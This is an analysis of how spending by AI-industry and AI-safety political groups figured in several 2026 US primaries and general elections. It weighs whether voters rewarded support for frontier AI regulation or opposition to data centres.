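Three Democrats' races drew special attention because of what they seemed to indicate about AI regulation. The spending figures in the table vary by source, partly because some sources count more committees.

| Candidate | Contest | Spending by AI groups | Closest rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee | Primary, North Carolina's 4th District, March | About $1.6 million for her | Nida Allam, who supported a data centre moratorium | Won by about 1,200 votes |
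| Alex Bores | Primary, New York's 12th District, June | $15–19 million for him, about $8 million against | Micah Lasher, who co-sponsored the RAISE Act | Lost, 35% to 39% with most votes counted |
| Scott Wiener | General election, California's 11th District, November | At least $3 million for him | Connie Chan, whom Nancy Pelosi endorsed | Won |

In Foushee's primary, AI safety money and the campaign against data centres backed different candidates. Public First's Democratic arm supported Foushee, while Sanders campaigned for Allam in Durham and promoted the moratorium he was about to introduce. NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left* reports that Foushee did not support a data centre proposed in the district either, but thought local leaders should decide. Voters who opposed the data centre could therefore have chosen either candidate.

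Allam also tried to use distrust of AI companies against the safety network. Her last advertisement attacked Foushee for benefiting from spending by a committee with ties to Anthropic, whose model the US military had reportedly used in its attack on Iran (The Intercept, 2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company in favour of stronger AI rules, but some voters could distrust it as much as any other AI company. Any campaign for frontier AI regulation faces this problem if it takes an AI company's money and also hopes to attract people who dislike AI companies.

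The $1.6 million was nearly three times what Foushee had reported raising by 11 February, and with a margin of only 1,200 votes, it could have decided the race. Many other things could have too, including $600,000 from a committee unconnected with AI. The close result therefore can't show whether Allam was right that "the AI lobby just bought its first seat". It certainly doesn't show that voters preferred frontier rules to a moratorium, since much of the argument was about Iran and outside money.

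Bores's defeat was less of a warning to supporters of AI regulation than it looked, because voters could not reject frontier regulation by choosing Lasher over him. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on data centres and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The two were the leading candidates and together won about 74% of the vote.

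Lasher had other advantages. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen him as a successor, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. His campaign emphasised his political experience, housing and affordability, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Although Lasher had supported a frontier law, he named everyday harms on election night, when he told the AI companies that he would not take their advice on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

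Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and Calvin said the backlash brought him close to winning. This is plausible, but the $15 million or more spent in his favour would also have raised his profile.

Wiener's victory is the best result for supporters of frontier regulation, because he wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that he beat Chan despite Pelosi's support for her. Pelosi had also opposed SB 1047, so the result shows that a politician can write such a bill despite a powerful party leader's objections and still win that leader's seat.

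Wiener's win has simpler explanations. *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) covers three of them. Campaign filings show at least $18 million behind Wiener and $5 million behind Chan. Public First Action, an AI-funded group, reportedly added $3 million to its support for him in October (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). Wiener's AI bills may have helped him indirectly by attracting that money, even if few voters had heard of them.

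### What voters rewarded

Several candidates who criticised data centres won in November. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown unseated a Republican senator he had called "the face of data centers". James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas after promising to end a tax exemption for data centres. The new governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine had all supported pauses in construction. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electricity prices.

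AI industry committees spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election, with $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%, though Graham's party may have mattered more than the nickname.

Democrats did well across the country, which makes it hard to attribute their victories to opposition to data centres. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. In Florida, for example, Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. Singer's loss is easier to explain by the Democrats' strong results nationally than by opposition to stronger AI safeguards.

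Primaries are a fairer test because the candidates belong to the same party. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed supported state and local moratoriums and won the Democratic Senate nomination against Haley Stevens, who did not support them (Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*). But in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee lost after attacking a Republican congressman for not opposing a huge data centre. Allam also lost in North Carolina. Opposing data centres seems useful to some candidates, but these contests don't show that it reliably wins elections.

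The evidence that voters rewarded support for frontier regulation is even weaker, though candidates who supported it do not seem to have lost many votes as a result. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won the June race for a state Senate seat after refusing White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. Lasher and Wiener, who supported frontier laws, also won. By July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had found no candidate who had clearly won or lost because of AI alone, and the November results provided no convincing example.

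El-Sayed came closest to combining the two causes. He supported local limits on data centres, a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. He called AI the most important issue of the election, but connected it to jobs and affordability. Curi listed his race as one that would help determine the strength of the AI safety movement in Congress. He won, which gave the movement a sympathetic senator regardless of whether his voters wanted a ban on superintelligence or lower electricity bills.
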